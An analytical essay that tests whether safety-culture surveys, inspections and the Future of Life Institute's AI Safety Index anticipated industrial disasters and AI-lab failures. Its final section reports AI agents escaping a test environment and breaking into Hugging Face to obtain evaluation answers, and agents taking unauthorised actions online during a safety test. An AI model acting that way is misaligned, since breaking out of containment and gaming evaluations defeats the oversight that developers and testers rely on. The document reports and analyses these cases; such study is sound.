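*Leading and lagging*, an earlier article by the same group (Payne, Bergman and colleagues, 2010), found a similar balance for fires, chemical releases and property damage. It seems to draw on the same company survey, so it is not independent support, but it shows which questions were correlated with incidents. The researchers compared 12 questions with 24 counts of incidents from the year before and the year after. Of the 288 correlations, 15 were statistically significant, about as many as one would expect by chance. Chance results would be scattered across the questions, though, and 14 of these came from just two.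 Nine came from a question about whether the site did "a good job of routine housekeeping", and five from one about whether it promptly corrected health and safety problems. The housekeeping question had a correlation of −0.40 with small fires in the year before the survey and −0.44 with those in the year after.

Answers about housekeeping may have predicted fires because clutter burns. Workers who report an untidy site are describing a hazard, as an inspector would, and their answers needn't reflect the values of the people who run it. The question that sounds most like safety culture was whether operators could take corrective action, including shutting down, when a safety device failed. Answers to it were unrelated to any of the incidents. Payne and colleagues suggest that workers at nearly all the sites felt free to act, which would leave too little variation to detect a relationship.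 Their figures count against this, because answers to that question varied more between sites than answers about housekeeping did.

Gas and oil leaks are more relevant to disasters than cuts and bruises, since a leak on an offshore platform can lead to an explosion. *Safety climate and hydrocarbon leaks* (2011) compared 28 installations using a survey of 2,188 people. Installations with a worse climate had more leaks in both the 12 months before the survey and the 12 months after it. Climate explained more of the differences in later leaks than technical indicators did. But an installation with old valves might leak in both years and have a discouraged crew when surveyed, so the valves may explain the later leaks as much as the climate does.

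### What the survey adds to the accident record

If a manager already knows which sites had accidents last year, the survey is worth paying for as a forecast only if it improves on that record. Beus and colleagues, Payne and colleagues, and Bergman and colleagues did not control for earlier accidents when they tested the forecasts, and the correlations from Neal and Griffin's study don't control for them either.

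Bergman and colleagues did publish the correlations between their variables, and these are enough for a rough check. The number of minor incidents at a site in the year before the survey had a correlation of 0.90 with the number in the year after. Climate had a correlation of −0.23 with the earlier count and −0.21 with the later one. The partial correlation, calculated in the same way as for the imaginary labs with culture ratings, is:

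(−0.21 − (−0.23 × 0.90)) / √((1 − 0.23²) × (1 − 0.90²)) = −0.003 / 0.42 ≈ −0.01

So for minor incidents in the following year, the survey added practically nothing to the previous year's count. The same calculation gives these results for the other periods and for more serious incidents:

| Later incidents | Correlation with climate | Correlation with the count for the year before the survey | Partial correlation with climate |
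|---|---|---|---|
| Minor, first year after | −0.21 | 0.90 | −0.01 |
| Minor, second year after | −0.26 | 0.71 | −0.14 |
| More serious, first year after | 0.08 | 0.71 | 0.08 |
| More serious, second year after | −0.10 | 0.70 | −0.17 |

The negative figures for the second year suggest that the survey might still be useful. Last year's accidents predict the year after next less reliably than they predict next year, and climate might take time to affect accidents. But with 42 sites, each partial correlation has a margin of error of about ±0.3, so each is consistent with both no predictive value and a moderately useful forecast.

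This check leaves out the researchers' adjustments for chemical hazards and the workforce, and it can't test the three-month forecast of serious incidents because the published correlations cover whole years. Like any test that holds past accidents fixed, it is also somewhat biased against the survey. Still, a manager at this company could have forecast next year's minor accidents just as well by looking up last year's.

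The survey could still be useful to a manager who lacks reliable accident records. Beus and colleagues cite an audit suggesting that as many as two thirds of injuries in American workplaces go unreported, partly because employees fear punishment or the loss of a bonus. A site where people fear reporting injuries may have a clean record despite a terrible safety climate. An anonymous survey might expose this, but a researcher who tested the survey against the official record would conclude that the survey was wrong.

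Near misses are even harder to count. Bergman and colleagues found that climate did not predict them, although a near miss often has the same causes as an accident and differs only in luck. Perhaps this is because a site with a good climate has fewer near misses but reports more of those it has. In the year after the survey, the average site's rate of reported near misses nearly doubled, while its rate of more serious incidents fell by about a fifth. A few sites seem to have produced most of the increase, perhaps because they had started to encourage reports. Bergman and colleagues note that a survey can itself act as a small safety intervention, since it shows employees that managers are interested in safety.

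### Changing the climate on purpose

Forecasts alone can't show that climate causes accidents, even after careful adjustment. Managers who care about safety may replace worn-out machines and earn their workers' trust. The site would then have a better climate and fewer injuries, even if the new machines caused the whole drop in injuries. A more convincing test is to change the climate at some workplaces and see whether accidents fall.

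Cooper and Phillips (2004), in *Exploratory analysis of the safety climate and safety behavior relationship*, surveyed manufacturing employees when their company began a programme to encourage safe behaviour, and again a year later. Employees' views on the importance of safety training predicted how safely they behaved. But the size of a change in safety climate scores did not necessarily match the change in behaviour, so a company relying on the survey alone could have misjudged its programme's results.

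Comparing the same workforce before and after a programme has a further weakness, because other things change in a year. A company might buy better equipment or lose its most experienced staff. To rule these explanations out, a researcher could choose half of a company's supervisors at random and coach them to talk with workers about safety every day, including when production is behind schedule. An inspector who didn't know which supervisors had been coached would check every supervisor's area for hazards before and after the coaching. If the coached supervisors' crews gave better survey answers and the inspector found fewer hazards in their areas, the coaching would be the likely cause of both.

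Even that result wouldn't prove that the improved climate had made the areas safer. The coached supervisors might have started clearing blocked exits, and their crews might have noticed and rated the climate higher. Surveying the crews every few weeks could help show which change came first, although supervisors can change what they say and what they do in the same week. The distinction hardly matters to a manager, since the coaching works either way, but it matters a great deal to someone who wants to use a climate score to explain a company's accidents.

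Injuries are also so rare in a single crew that most experiments of this kind would have to measure behaviour and hazards instead. Jiang, Lavaysse and Probst (2018), in *Safety climate and safety outcomes*, combined 120 samples totalling 81,213 people and found that the best type of questionnaire depends on the outcome being predicted. Questionnaires written for one industry predicted safe behaviour better than general ones did. General questionnaires were better at predicting adverse events other than accidents and injuries, and neither type had a clear advantage in predicting accidents and injuries. An experiment that finds safer behaviour is therefore encouraging, but it does not show that the same questionnaire is the best one for forecasting harm.

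### When there are few sites and few accidents

Nuclear power resembles AI development more closely than warehouse work does, because a plant can operate for decades without the accident people fear most. *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance* (Morrow, Koves and Barnes, 2014) used a survey of staff at 97 per cent of American nuclear plants. The country had only about 65 plant sites, so even near-complete coverage of the industry gives researchers few cases. With 63 sites, for example, a correlation of 0.30 would have a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 0.06 to 0.51.

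As with injuries, a correlation between the survey and the same year's performance may reflect what the staff remember, so the following year's performance is a better test. The researcher would also have to control for the earlier year's performance, and with so few plants the result would be very uncertain.

In 2004 the commissioners of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) told its staff to pay more attention to safety culture when overseeing reactors, but not to survey plant personnel. Staff were to rely instead on inspectors' observations and other information the agency already had. The commissioners wanted inspectors to have "more objective findings" to work with. Inspectors can see whether a plant has fixed a faulty pump, and nobody at the plant can improve the result by giving agreeable answers. But inspectors may also know about last year's shutdown, which leaves them open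 to the same halo effect as the reviewers of AI labs.

### From factories to AI labs

The chemical company's most severe category covered deaths, permanent disabilities and damage of more than $150,000. Its 42 sites had too few such incidents in four years for Bergman and colleagues to analyse. The evidence that surveys forecast accidents therefore comes from cuts, sprains, small fires and leaks. People who worry about AI labs mostly worry about much worse events, some of which have never happened.

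Forecasts of minor accidents would still be useful if minor and major accidents had the same causes. Beus and colleagues note that a series of minor injuries often comes before a severe one. Bergman and colleagues allow that the causes may differ. Someone may trip on the stairs because their mind wandered, while a maintenance worker may fall from a height because managers put the schedule first. If severe accidents usually result from management decisions like that, a survey could be good at identifying sites where inattention causes minor accidents but still miss the sites where severe accidents are likely.

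The leak study suggests that AI labs could make the problem easier by forecasting events that could lead to a disaster and happen often enough to count. A lab could record how often a team launches a model before finishing the planned safety tests, gives an AI agent more access than the rules allow, or switches off monitoring to save time. It might have dozens of these events in a year. As with the factory's near misses, though, a team that starts reporting them honestly will seem to get worse. Counts from computer logs would be better where possible, since they don't depend on anyone's willingness to report.

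Employees of AI labs may also be less able than factory workers to judge the danger. The survey questions that did best in the chemical plants concerned things any worker could see, such as clutter and unrepaired faults. An engineer can't tell by looking at a model that it will behave badly in an untested situation, but can see whether managers fixed the problems found in the last round of tests. A lab's survey would probably work best if it asked about those fixes and about what managers do when a test threatens a launch date. Jiang, Lavaysse and Probst quote a trucking industry question that would need very little rewriting for a lab. It asks whether managers care more about on-time delivery than about the driver's safety.

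Factory accidents also differ from AI harms in who gets hurt. Factory workers injure themselves and their colleagues, so they soon hear about accidents and have a personal reason to care. The people harmed by an AI model are usually outsiders, and the team that trained it may never learn of the harm. Accidents might then influence the survey less, which would make it less circular. But if staff hear about a harm only when it becomes a scandal, their answers will reflect the same news stories that influence the outside reviewers.

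Perhaps the most important limit is that Bergman and colleagues' 42 sites all belonged to one company, with the same top managers, questionnaire and definition of an incident. Their results give some indication of which of a company's sites needs attention, but little of whether one company is safer than another. An AI lab could do the equivalent by comparing its teams. A large lab might have 40 teams, more than the number of leading labs in the world, and its managers could act on the results without publishing a grade.

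Comparing labs would be harder. Employees at one lab might be more critical because they expect more, or because the lab hires people who worry about AI. Employees might also be less candid if the results would appear in a public rating, particularly if they owned shares in the company. With the anonymous survey that the Future of Life Institute wants from each company, reviewers would certainly know more than they do now. But two labs just above and just below the institute's 70 per cent benchmark might differ only in how frank their employees are.

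The results would also go out of date. Bergman and colleagues expect large changes in staff, a merger or a major new safety programme to make a survey obsolete, and AI labs often go through such changes. A lab that surveyed its teams every three months could see how quickly its forecasts became less accurate, and whether they were better than forecasts made from each team's earlier record. The chemical company could have compared the two kinds of forecast with data it already had.

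## What did safety culture assessments say shortly before major accidents?

Disasters are too rare to study with average correlations, but a few well-known ones happened at sites where safety culture or safety management had already been assessed. The assessors did not know a disaster would follow, so hindsight could not influence them as it can influence accident investigators.

| Site and event | Earlier assessment | Who took part | Overall verdict |
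|---|---|---|---|
| Snorre A, gas blowout, 28 November 2004 | Safety culture survey, 2003 | People working on the platform | Favourable |
| Texas City, explosion, 23 March 2005 | Survey and interviews, late 2004 | 1,080 employees surveyed, 112 people interviewed | Very unfavourable |
| Deepwater Horizon, blowout and explosion, 20 April 2010 | Interviews and focus groups, March 2010 | At least 40 workers | "Relatively strong" |
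| Davis-Besse, severe corrosion found in March 2002 | The regulator's routine assessments | Government inspectors | Good performer |

Snorre A is an oil and gas platform off Norway, Texas City was a BP refinery, Deepwater Horizon was a drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico, and Davis-Besse is a nuclear power plant in Ohio.

### Personal safety and process safety

Companies in these industries distinguish personal safety from process safety. Personal safety means protecting workers from everyday injuries such as falls, cuts and vehicle accidents. Process safety means keeping dangerous materials under control, so that a refinery doesn't release a cloud of fuel and an oil well doesn't blow out.

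A site can reduce minor injuries while neglecting the hazards that cause major accidents. Handrails and seat belts prevent injuries but don't stop a corroded pipe from bursting. Minor injuries are also common enough to count every month, so a manager who reduces them can show results within a year, whereas a neglected pipe may hold for another ten years. The National Academy of Engineering and National Research Council's *Macondo Well Deepwater Horizon Blowout* (2012) concludes that large accidents can arise from causes mostly unrelated to those that occupational safety programmes target.

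Much of the evidence on this question comes from disasters at sites with good injury records. These cases show that a low injury rate does not rule out a disaster, but they can't show that the rate is worthless, because many sites with low injury rates never have a disaster.

### Texas City

In late 2004 the manager of the Texas City refinery had consultants from the Telos Group survey its staff. He wanted the "brutal facts" after a fatal accident that September, according to ISHN's *BP refinery audit uncovers widespread cracks in safety culture*. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's investigation report on the later explosion, *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), describes what the consultants found.

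Employees told the consultants that production and budgets came before safety, that the site was short of staff and training, and that much of the equipment was in poor condition. Many felt that investigators blamed whoever had been hurt. Workers also thought their managers worried too much about seat belts and not enough about a catastrophe. The consultants reported an "exceptional degree of fear of catastrophic incidents" and said they had never seen such intense worry among the people closest to the equipment. Experienced contractors pointed out hazards they would not expect to find at other plants in the area.

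Telos delivered its report in January 2005. On 23 March, operators restarting part of the refinery overfilled a tower with flammable liquid, which escaped through a stack open to the air. The vapour ignited, and the explosion killed 15 people and injured 180. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that faulty instruments, understaffing and inadequate training had contributed, in line with the employees' complaints.

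In July 2004 the site reported its "best ever" rate of recordable injuries. Six days before the explosion, the manager told supervisors that safety performance in 2005 might also be the best ever. Insurance Journal (2012) reported that contract workers had just returned to their trailers from a lunch celebrating a good safety record when the explosion happened.

An injury rate can be low even in a year with several deaths, because it counts a death as one case, the same as a cut that needs stitches. Three people died at Texas City in 2004. BP also tracked a more relevant figure, the number of times material escaped from pipes and vessels, which rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004.

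Some of the fear that Telos recorded probably came from past accidents. In November 2004, around the time of the survey, managers showed all the supervisors photographs of the 23 workers who had died at the site since 1974, along with a slide headed "Texas City is not a safe place to work". The following March, the refinery's safety plan warned that someone would probably be killed at the site within 12 to 18 months. The forecast proved correct, but anyone with the list of deaths could have made it, because 23 deaths in 30 years is an average of one every 16 months.

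The survey added reasons that managers could not have learned from a list of deaths, such as operators' distrust of their equipment and the belief among staff that cost cutting mattered more than protection. The survey was also better evidence than the injury rate of how bad an accident might be.

BP's executives heard the warning but did little about it. In February 2005 the refinery's managers told two of them about the survey's main findings, the three deaths and a backlog of unfinished safety work. BP had already ordered a 25 per cent cut in the refinery's budget for 2005, and the site manager had won back less than half of the cut. An executive later told investigators that the leadership had considered intervening further but had not done so because injury rates had improved.

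### Deepwater Horizon

After four fatal accidents, Transocean, which owned the Deepwater Horizon rig and leased it to BP, hired the risk management firm Lloyd's Register to review safety culture in its North American operations. Two reviewers visited the rig from 12 to 16 March 2010 and spoke to at least 40 workers, according to a *New York Times* report relayed by the law firm Parker Waichman. Five weeks later the well blew out and the rig exploded, killing 11 people.

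The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016) quotes the reviewers' favourable verdict that the rig was "relatively strong" in many core aspects of safety management. They found that almost everyone felt able to raise safety concerns and expected a response if the rig's own managers could deal with the matter. However, the summary containing this verdict is dated 2 July 2010, about ten weeks after the explosion, so only the fieldwork was certainly free of hindsight. Hindsight should, if anything, have made the summary harsher, although Transocean had an obvious interest in a favourable one.

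Some of the detailed answers don't fit the verdict. According to Reuters' *Gulf rig worker survey showed safety concerns*, fewer than half the workers felt they could, without reprisals, report actions that had led to a risky situation, such as forgetting a step or damaging equipment. The reviewers noted that this seemed to contradict their opinion of trust on the rig. They suggested that much of the fear concerned dropped objects, which would fit their other findings.

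They may have been right about the dropped objects. One worker wrote of being terrified of being fired for dropping anything from a height, even above an empty, fenced-off area. But a worker who expects to be fired for dropping a spanner may be just as reluctant to admit misreading a pressure gauge.

Workers also complained that drilling took priority over planned maintenance. One said the rig had never been in dry dock in its nine years, according to a passage of the *New York Times* report reproduced by the Society of Environmental Journalists. Energy Voice reports that inspectors listed at least 36 pieces of equipment whose poor condition might cause deaths, serious injuries or environmental damage. Workers trusted the rig's managers but felt they had little influence higher up in the company.

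The injury record was again reassuring. Aubrey Daniels International's *Employees Have Spoken…Fear and Failed Leadership Prove Disastrous in Safety* quotes a Transocean spokesman as saying that the rig had gone seven years without a lost-time incident, an injury that keeps someone off work. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board points out that the crew judged the rig's safety by the same measure. Their good opinion of its safety was therefore partly based on past outcomes that had little to do with blowouts.

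The Board concluded that both BP and Transocean had given more attention to personal safety than to the barriers against a major accident. The companies had repeatedly changed the procedure for temporarily sealing the well without first assessing the dangers. Crew members had told Lloyd's Register that Transocean's method of planning risky tasks was sound, but the Board found that the company had not properly applied its planning and risk management at this well. *US Coast Guard slams Transocean* (2011) reported the Coast Guard inquiry's finding that poor maintenance, inadequate training and bypassed alarms had kept the crew from shutting down the well after the blowout.

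The reviewers may have described relations on the rig accurately, but they were wrong to give those relations more weight in their overall verdict than the workers' complaints about maintenance and reprisals.

Assessors can rate a company's safety culture favourably even when they know about the disaster. In an assessment BP commissioned after the explosion, the assessors credited the company with "a well elaborated safety culture", citing its policies and its efforts to learn from incidents. The Board observes that they did not examine whether anyone had followed the policies at the well.

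### Snorre A

A 2003 survey of safety culture on Snorre A was also favourable. Antonsen's *Assessing safety culture* compared the survey's results with two investigations of the later blowout to judge how well such surveys predict accidents.

In November 2004, workers on the Snorre A platform were pulling tubing out of a damaged well to reuse part of it. The movement sucked gas up into the well, and the gas escaped through the seabed until the sea beneath the platform seemed to boil. Of the 216 people on board, 35 stayed and stopped the blowout the next morning by pumping heavy mud into the well. Nobody died, but Lindberg, in *Blowout on Snorre A*, quotes the Norwegian regulator's view that "only chance and favourable circumstances" had prevented a major accident.

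The regulator identified 28 breaches of the rules, the earliest more than a year old. They included poor risk assessment, too little involvement by managers and inadequate barriers in the well. Equinor (2005), then called Statoil, acknowledged after its own inquiry that the organisation had not sufficiently welcomed professional objections and critical questions. It also said safety had been improving in recent years.

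One likely reason for the disagreement is that staff on land committed 21 of the 28 breaches while planning the work, and only seven occurred on the platform. People on the platform could have answered every question honestly without knowing what the planners were doing. Similarly, Deepwater Horizon's crew were happy with the managers they saw every day but much less happy with the company beyond the rig.

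The 2003 survey was also out of date by November 2004, when Statoil decided to reuse the damaged well. Statoil had taken over the platform only in January 2003, as its third operator in just over three years, so even an accurate survey that year would have described an organisation that was still changing.

The assessment may have been partly accurate, since the crew could have had good habits even if the organisation they worked for had bad ones. The regulator praised the commitment of those who stayed on board. According to an analysis in World Oil (2008), the crew's imagination in working out what was happening saved the platform, but a culture of business performance had led to the loss of control.

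The later investigations aren't a perfect standard either. *Culture as a tool and stumbling block for learning* (2015), a study of Norwegian petroleum regulation, warns that investigators who explain a decision by "poor culture" may stop looking for its causes too soon. It also suggests that such language may have encouraged companies to focus on enforcing compliance. Still, a survey meant as an early warning should have found some sign of 28 breaches, whatever caused them.

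### Davis-Besse

The assessors at Davis-Besse were inspectors from the NRC, the American nuclear regulator, rather than consultants using questionnaires. In March 2002 workers discovered that leaking coolant, which contains boric acid, had corroded a cavity in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. The lid is one of the barriers that prevent a release of radioactive material. The leak had gone unchecked for more than four years, according to EHS Today.

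The plant had shown plenty of warning signs. In 1999, for example, workers had to clean boric acid and corrosion deposits off its air coolers nine times, after several years in which the coolers had needed no cleaning. Nuclear Engineering International quotes the owner, FirstEnergy, as saying that it had recognised the individual problems but not their "collective significance".

The NRC missed the problem too. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), an audit for the United States Congress, found that the NRC had considered FirstEnergy a good performer and had therefore carried out fewer inspections and asked fewer questions. According to *Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*, an NRC task force concluded that the agency had also failed to incorporate information it already had into its assessments of the plant's safety.

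A good rating led to less inspection, which made problems harder to find, and the lack of known problems then supported the good rating. This circularity is different from blaming an accident on a poor safety culture when the accident is the only evidence of that culture. A regulator that inspects highly rated companies less often can expect the same result, unless it also inspects some of them at random.

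A proper study of the plant's culture came only after the discovery. For *Safety Culture Evaluation of the Davis-Besse Nuclear Power Station* (2003), consultants from Performance, Safety, and Health Associates surveyed staff, held 88 interviews and watched people at work. They looked for five characteristics of a good safety culture, including clear accountability and a habit of learning from experience, and found that none was yet clearly evident.

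The same study might not have exposed the danger in 2001, when the plant still had a good reputation. The consultants had read several reports on the causes of the corrosion before they arrived, and the staff they interviewed had lived through a year-long shutdown. Without that background, the consultants might have reached a different verdict, and employees might have told them different things.

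### Which answers pointed to the danger

In the assessments at Texas City and on Deepwater Horizon, the most useful answers were about fear of reporting mistakes, postponed maintenance, and whether senior managers would act on bad news. Statoil's inquiry suggests that how senior managers responded to bad news was also a problem at Snorre A.

Questions about trust between colleagues, support from immediate supervisors and the quality of procedures did much worse. Deepwater Horizon's crew gave encouraging answers to all of them. As in the chemical company's survey, the better questions concerned things workers can see, such as whether anyone has repaired a valve or what happened to the last person who admitted a mistake. Workers usually can't tell whether the defences against a rare accident would work.

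Whether a site passes can also depend on how a question is worded. A month before it exploded, Deepwater Horizon would probably have met the Future of Life Institute's 70 per cent benchmark for raising concerns without fear, because almost everyone felt able to raise them with the rig's managers. It would have failed if the question had been whether workers could report their own mistakes without reprisal. An AI lab's survey could likewise include a question about whether engineers would admit to skipping a test.

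These conclusions depend on only two sites, and hindsight affects which answers seem useful. Telos and Lloyd's Register collected many complaints, and a reader who knows how each accident happened will notice the ones that match. A third of Deepwater Horizon's workers also believed that Transocean's 2007 merger with a rival had harmed safety. If confusion between the merged companies' procedures had sunk the rig, that answer would now seem the obvious warning.

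The most specific warning at Texas City was in the computer records rather than the survey, because the records showed which task was dangerous. In the five years before the explosion, operators had filled the same tower beyond the range of its level gauge in more than three quarters of its start-ups. They did not report this, which the survey helps explain, and managers did not review the records. Eight earlier incidents had also involved the stack from which the liquid escaped, but BP had investigated only two of them as safety incidents.

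### The same findings without a disaster

All four cases are well known because something went badly wrong. They can show whether an assessment recorded or missed a danger, but not how often assessors find the same problems at sites that keep operating safely. Calculating that false-alarm rate would require assessments from many sites, whether or not they later had accidents.

Lloyd's Register's review allows a small comparison between Deepwater Horizon and three other Transocean rigs that did not blow out. About 54 per cent of workers on Deepwater Horizon feared reprisals for reporting problems, compared with 43 per cent across all four rigs, according to Energy Voice. If the reviewers questioned equal numbers on each rig, the average for the other three was about 39 per cent. Deepwater Horizon was worse, but with about 40 workers per rig, the 15-point gap could be due to chance. Nearly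 40 per cent of workers across the four rigs also said the company usually investigated problems only to find someone to blame.

In 2009 Britain's safety regulator visited four Transocean rigs in the North Sea and praised their training and communication, but criticised a culture of "discipline, blame and zero tolerance", as SHP's *Blame culture prominent on Transocean rigs* reported. Norway's petroleum regulator surveyed offshore managers and workers' representatives before the Deepwater Horizon accident. Respondents described pressure to save time and money, and operations that began without risk analyses, according to NewsInEnglish.no. No disaster like Deepwater Horizon followed in British or Norwegian waters.

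After the explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, an independent panel found "material deficiencies" in safety at all five of the company's American refineries, including the four that had not exploded, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board. Hindsight may have made the panel stricter. A poll of union leaders at 51 refineries also found that conditions like those at Texas City were widespread. About half of the sites were as dangerous, judging by the headline of HR Specialist's *Survey says half of refineries as dangerous as BP Texas City*. The union leaders also knew about the explosion, and they had an interest in drawing attention to poor conditions.

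An internal BP audit from March 2004 avoids the problem of hindsight because it came a year before the explosion. Auditors in London reviewed the previous year's safety audits of 35 business units around the world and found problems with leadership and accountability in 28 of them.

Such a common finding can do little to identify the next site of a disaster. The probability of a disaster at a unit with the finding is:

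average probability of a disaster × (share of disaster sites with the finding) / (share of all sites with the finding)

When 80% of all units have poor leadership, learning that a particular unit has it can raise that unit's estimated risk of disaster by at most a quarter (1 / 0.8 = 1.25), even if every unit heading for a disaster has it. If only half of all units had poor leadership, the same finding could double the estimate.

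An audit that found no leadership problems would be more informative in that case, because none of the seven units without them would be heading for a disaster. But this assumes that auditors never miss a dangerous site, which the favourable verdicts on Snorre A and Davis-Besse give us reason to doubt.

How bad a problem is may matter more than whether it exists. Telos's consultants said that Texas City's history of leadership changes and the intensity of its workers' fear were the worst they had seen. A yes-or-no audit finding would not have recorded that. Consultants who use the same questionnaire at many sites could compare scores from sites that later had major accidents with scores from sites that didn't, if their clients allowed them to publish the results.

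## Have ratings of AI labs anticipated later failures?

The Future of Life Institute has published four editions of its AI Safety Index since December 2024, and several of the companies it grades have since had serious failures. A low grade given before a failure can't have been a reaction to it, so the earlier editions allow a rough test of whether the grades predict future failures as well as reflect past ones.

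### Four editions

The table shows each company's grade and rank, and its overall score where the institute reported that score to two decimal places. The Summer editions came out in July and the Winter edition in December.

| Company | December 2024 | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C (1st) | C+, 2.64 (1st) | C+, 2.67 (1st) | C+, 2.66 (1st) |
| OpenAI | D+ (3rd) | C, 2.10 (2nd) | C+, 2.31 (2nd) | C, 2.28 (2nd) |
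| Google DeepMind | D+ (2nd) | C-, 1.76 (3rd) | C, 2.08 (3rd) | C, 2.01 (3rd) |
| Meta | F (6th) | D, 1.06 (5th) | D, 1.10 (6th) | D+, 1.32 (4th) |
| xAI | D- (5th) | D, 1.23 (4th) | D, 1.17 (4th) | F, 0.65 (7th) |
| Z.ai (earlier Zhipu AI) | D (4th) | F, 0.62 (6th) | D, 1.12 (5th) | D-, 0.88 (5th) |
| DeepSeek | – | F, 0.37 (7th) | D, 1.02 (7th) | F, 0.47 (8th) |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | – | D-, 0.98 (8th) | D-, 0.87 (6th) |
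| Mistral | – | – | – | F, 0.33 (9th) |

The Index changed over this period. The first edition, Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024), had 42 indicators, according to Tom's Guide's *Meta gets an F in first AI safety scorecard*. The Winter 2025 edition had 35, and the Summer 2026 edition kept those and added two, on safety incidents and military use. These last two editions are the easiest to compare because six of the seven reviewers in 2026 had also served on the Winter panel. But letter grades can still exaggerate a change. OpenAI went from C+ to C because its score fell by 0.03.

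A reader of the first edition would have expected the worst from Meta and xAI. Both later had scandals involving minors. xAI's was over Grok's images, and Meta's was over court filings alleging that Mark Zuckerberg had approved minors' access to romantic chatbots despite warnings from staff. Meta calls this a selective reading of the documents. The chance of picking that pair at random from the six companies was 1 in 15. But this way of scoring the forecast is generous, because someone judging the companies by lawsuits over users' deaths would have named OpenAI and Google instead, and Meta's alleged conduct may have begun before the panel graded it.

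The 2025 editions were a less clear warning about either company. xAI ranked fourth in both editions, although only 0.19 points separated fourth place from eighth in Winter 2025.

### xAI and the Grok images

In January 2026, users of the social network X used Grok to undress or sexualise real people, including children, in photographs. The Future of Life Institute cites researchers' estimate of about 3 million sexualised images in less than two weeks, including around 23,000 of children. xAI first blamed its users. On 15 January it said it had stopped Grok's account on X from editing real people into revealing clothing, but journalists found that the separate Grok app could still do it. xAI's response is better evidence about its culture than the number of images, because by then the company knew about the harm.

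The institute stopped collecting evidence for the Winter 2025 edition on 8 November, two months before the scandal. In that edition, xAI was the only company to receive an F for Current Harms. None of the seven indicators then in that domain recorded incidents. This is the best evidence so far that part of the Index anticipated a failure.

This is only one case, and a random choice among eight companies would have picked xAI one time in eight. The result also depends on choosing the right domain with hindsight, since xAI's D+ for Safety Frameworks was level with Meta's grade and better than those of all three Chinese companies. Reviewers may also have remembered Grok's racially charged statements of May 2025, in which case the F partly reflected an earlier incident. News readers also had reason to worry about xAI without the Index, because Fortune (2025) was already reporting concern in July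 2025 that the company had released Grok 4 without a safety report.

After the scandal xAI fell from fourth place to seventh, and it would be natural to suppose that the new incident indicator caused the fall. The domain grades suggest otherwise:

| Domain, Winter 2025 → Summer 2026 | xAI | DeepSeek | Z.ai | Alibaba Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | D → D- | D → F | D+ → F | D → F |
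| Current Harms | F → F | D+ → D- | D → C- | D+ → C- |
| Safety Frameworks | D+ → D | F → F | D- → D- | F → D- |
| Existential Safety | F → F | F → F | F → F | F → F |
| Governance and Accountability | D → F | D → F | D → F | D+ → D- |
| Information Sharing | C → D | C- → D- | C- → D | D+ → D |

xAI's overall score fell by 0.52. It already had an F for Current Harms, so that grade could not get any worse. The score behind the F could have dropped from just under 0.7 to zero, but the domain counts for only a sixth of the total, so this would have cost xAI at most 0.12 points. At least 0.40 points came from the other five domains.

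A halo effect could explain some of xAI's 0.40-point drop, if reviewers appalled by the images also marked its governance more harshly. But DeepSeek had no scandal on that scale and fell by 0.55. All four companies in the table scored lower in Risk Assessment, Governance and Accountability, and Information Sharing. The panel may have become stricter with companies that disclose little. For the first time, xAI also did not return the institute's survey, which probably lowered its score.

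The three Chinese companies lost 0.30 points on average. If xAI had lost the same amount, it would have scored 0.87, level with Alibaba Cloud and just behind Z.ai. So it would probably have dropped to about sixth place even without the scandal.

### The pledges to pause

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had each pledged to pause development if their models approached specified danger thresholds. By the Summer 2026 edition, all four had weakened or withdrawn those pledges. In the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic replaced a commitment to pause unilaterally with a promise to consider pausing, depending on what its competitors did. OpenAI's framework lets it adjust its requirements if rivals behave differently. One reviewer said Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

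A pledge does not bind a company's leaders if they can rewrite it, however firmly they word it. The Winter 2025 grades did not show how easily Anthropic could withdraw its pledge. In that edition, the Future of Life Institute advised the company to make its thresholds measurable and its evaluations more independent, but did not address the pledge's durability.

The grades barely registered the retreat once it had happened:

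| Company | Safety Frameworks, Winter 2025 | Safety Frameworks, Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C |
| Meta | D+ | C- |

Anthropic's grade rose in the same edition in which reviewers criticised it for dropping the pledge, and its overall score moved by only 0.01. The reviewers thought Anthropic's framework was the most detailed, with defined risk tiers and outside reviews of its risk reports, and these strengths may have outweighed the loss of the pledge. But a regulator would have been wrong to take the steady C+ as a sign that Anthropic was as firmly committed as before.

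Anthropic's score hardly changed when its leaders released themselves from a promise. The score for constraints on Haiti's rulers had the opposite fault, because it changed sharply with every coup. Readers can't learn much from either score about which rules would survive if the leaders changed their minds.

In June 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each said they supported having the option to slow or pause the most advanced AI development, but neither offered to stop before the others. Their conditions required several well-funded companies in several countries, including the United States and China, to stop at the same time under identical and verifiable terms.

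### After the evidence closed

The institute stopped collecting evidence for the Summer 2026 edition on 3 June, so later events are a fresh test of its ratings. Most of the known trouble since then has been at the two companies with the highest scores.

In July, OpenAI agents escaped from a controlled test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation. In August, *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* (Stokel-Walker) reported that agents running on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models had taken unauthorised actions online during a British safety evaluation.

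The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* reports that the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had left OpenAI, calling its culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and slows down when it needs to, according to *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* in Digital Market Reports.

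The Summer 2026 panel had given Anthropic a B and OpenAI a C for Governance and Accountability, the two best grades in that category, so low grades did not foreshadow these departures. The next panel can count the departures as evidence about reporting culture, but if it lowers the labs' grades as a result, it would be circular to use those grades to explain the departures.

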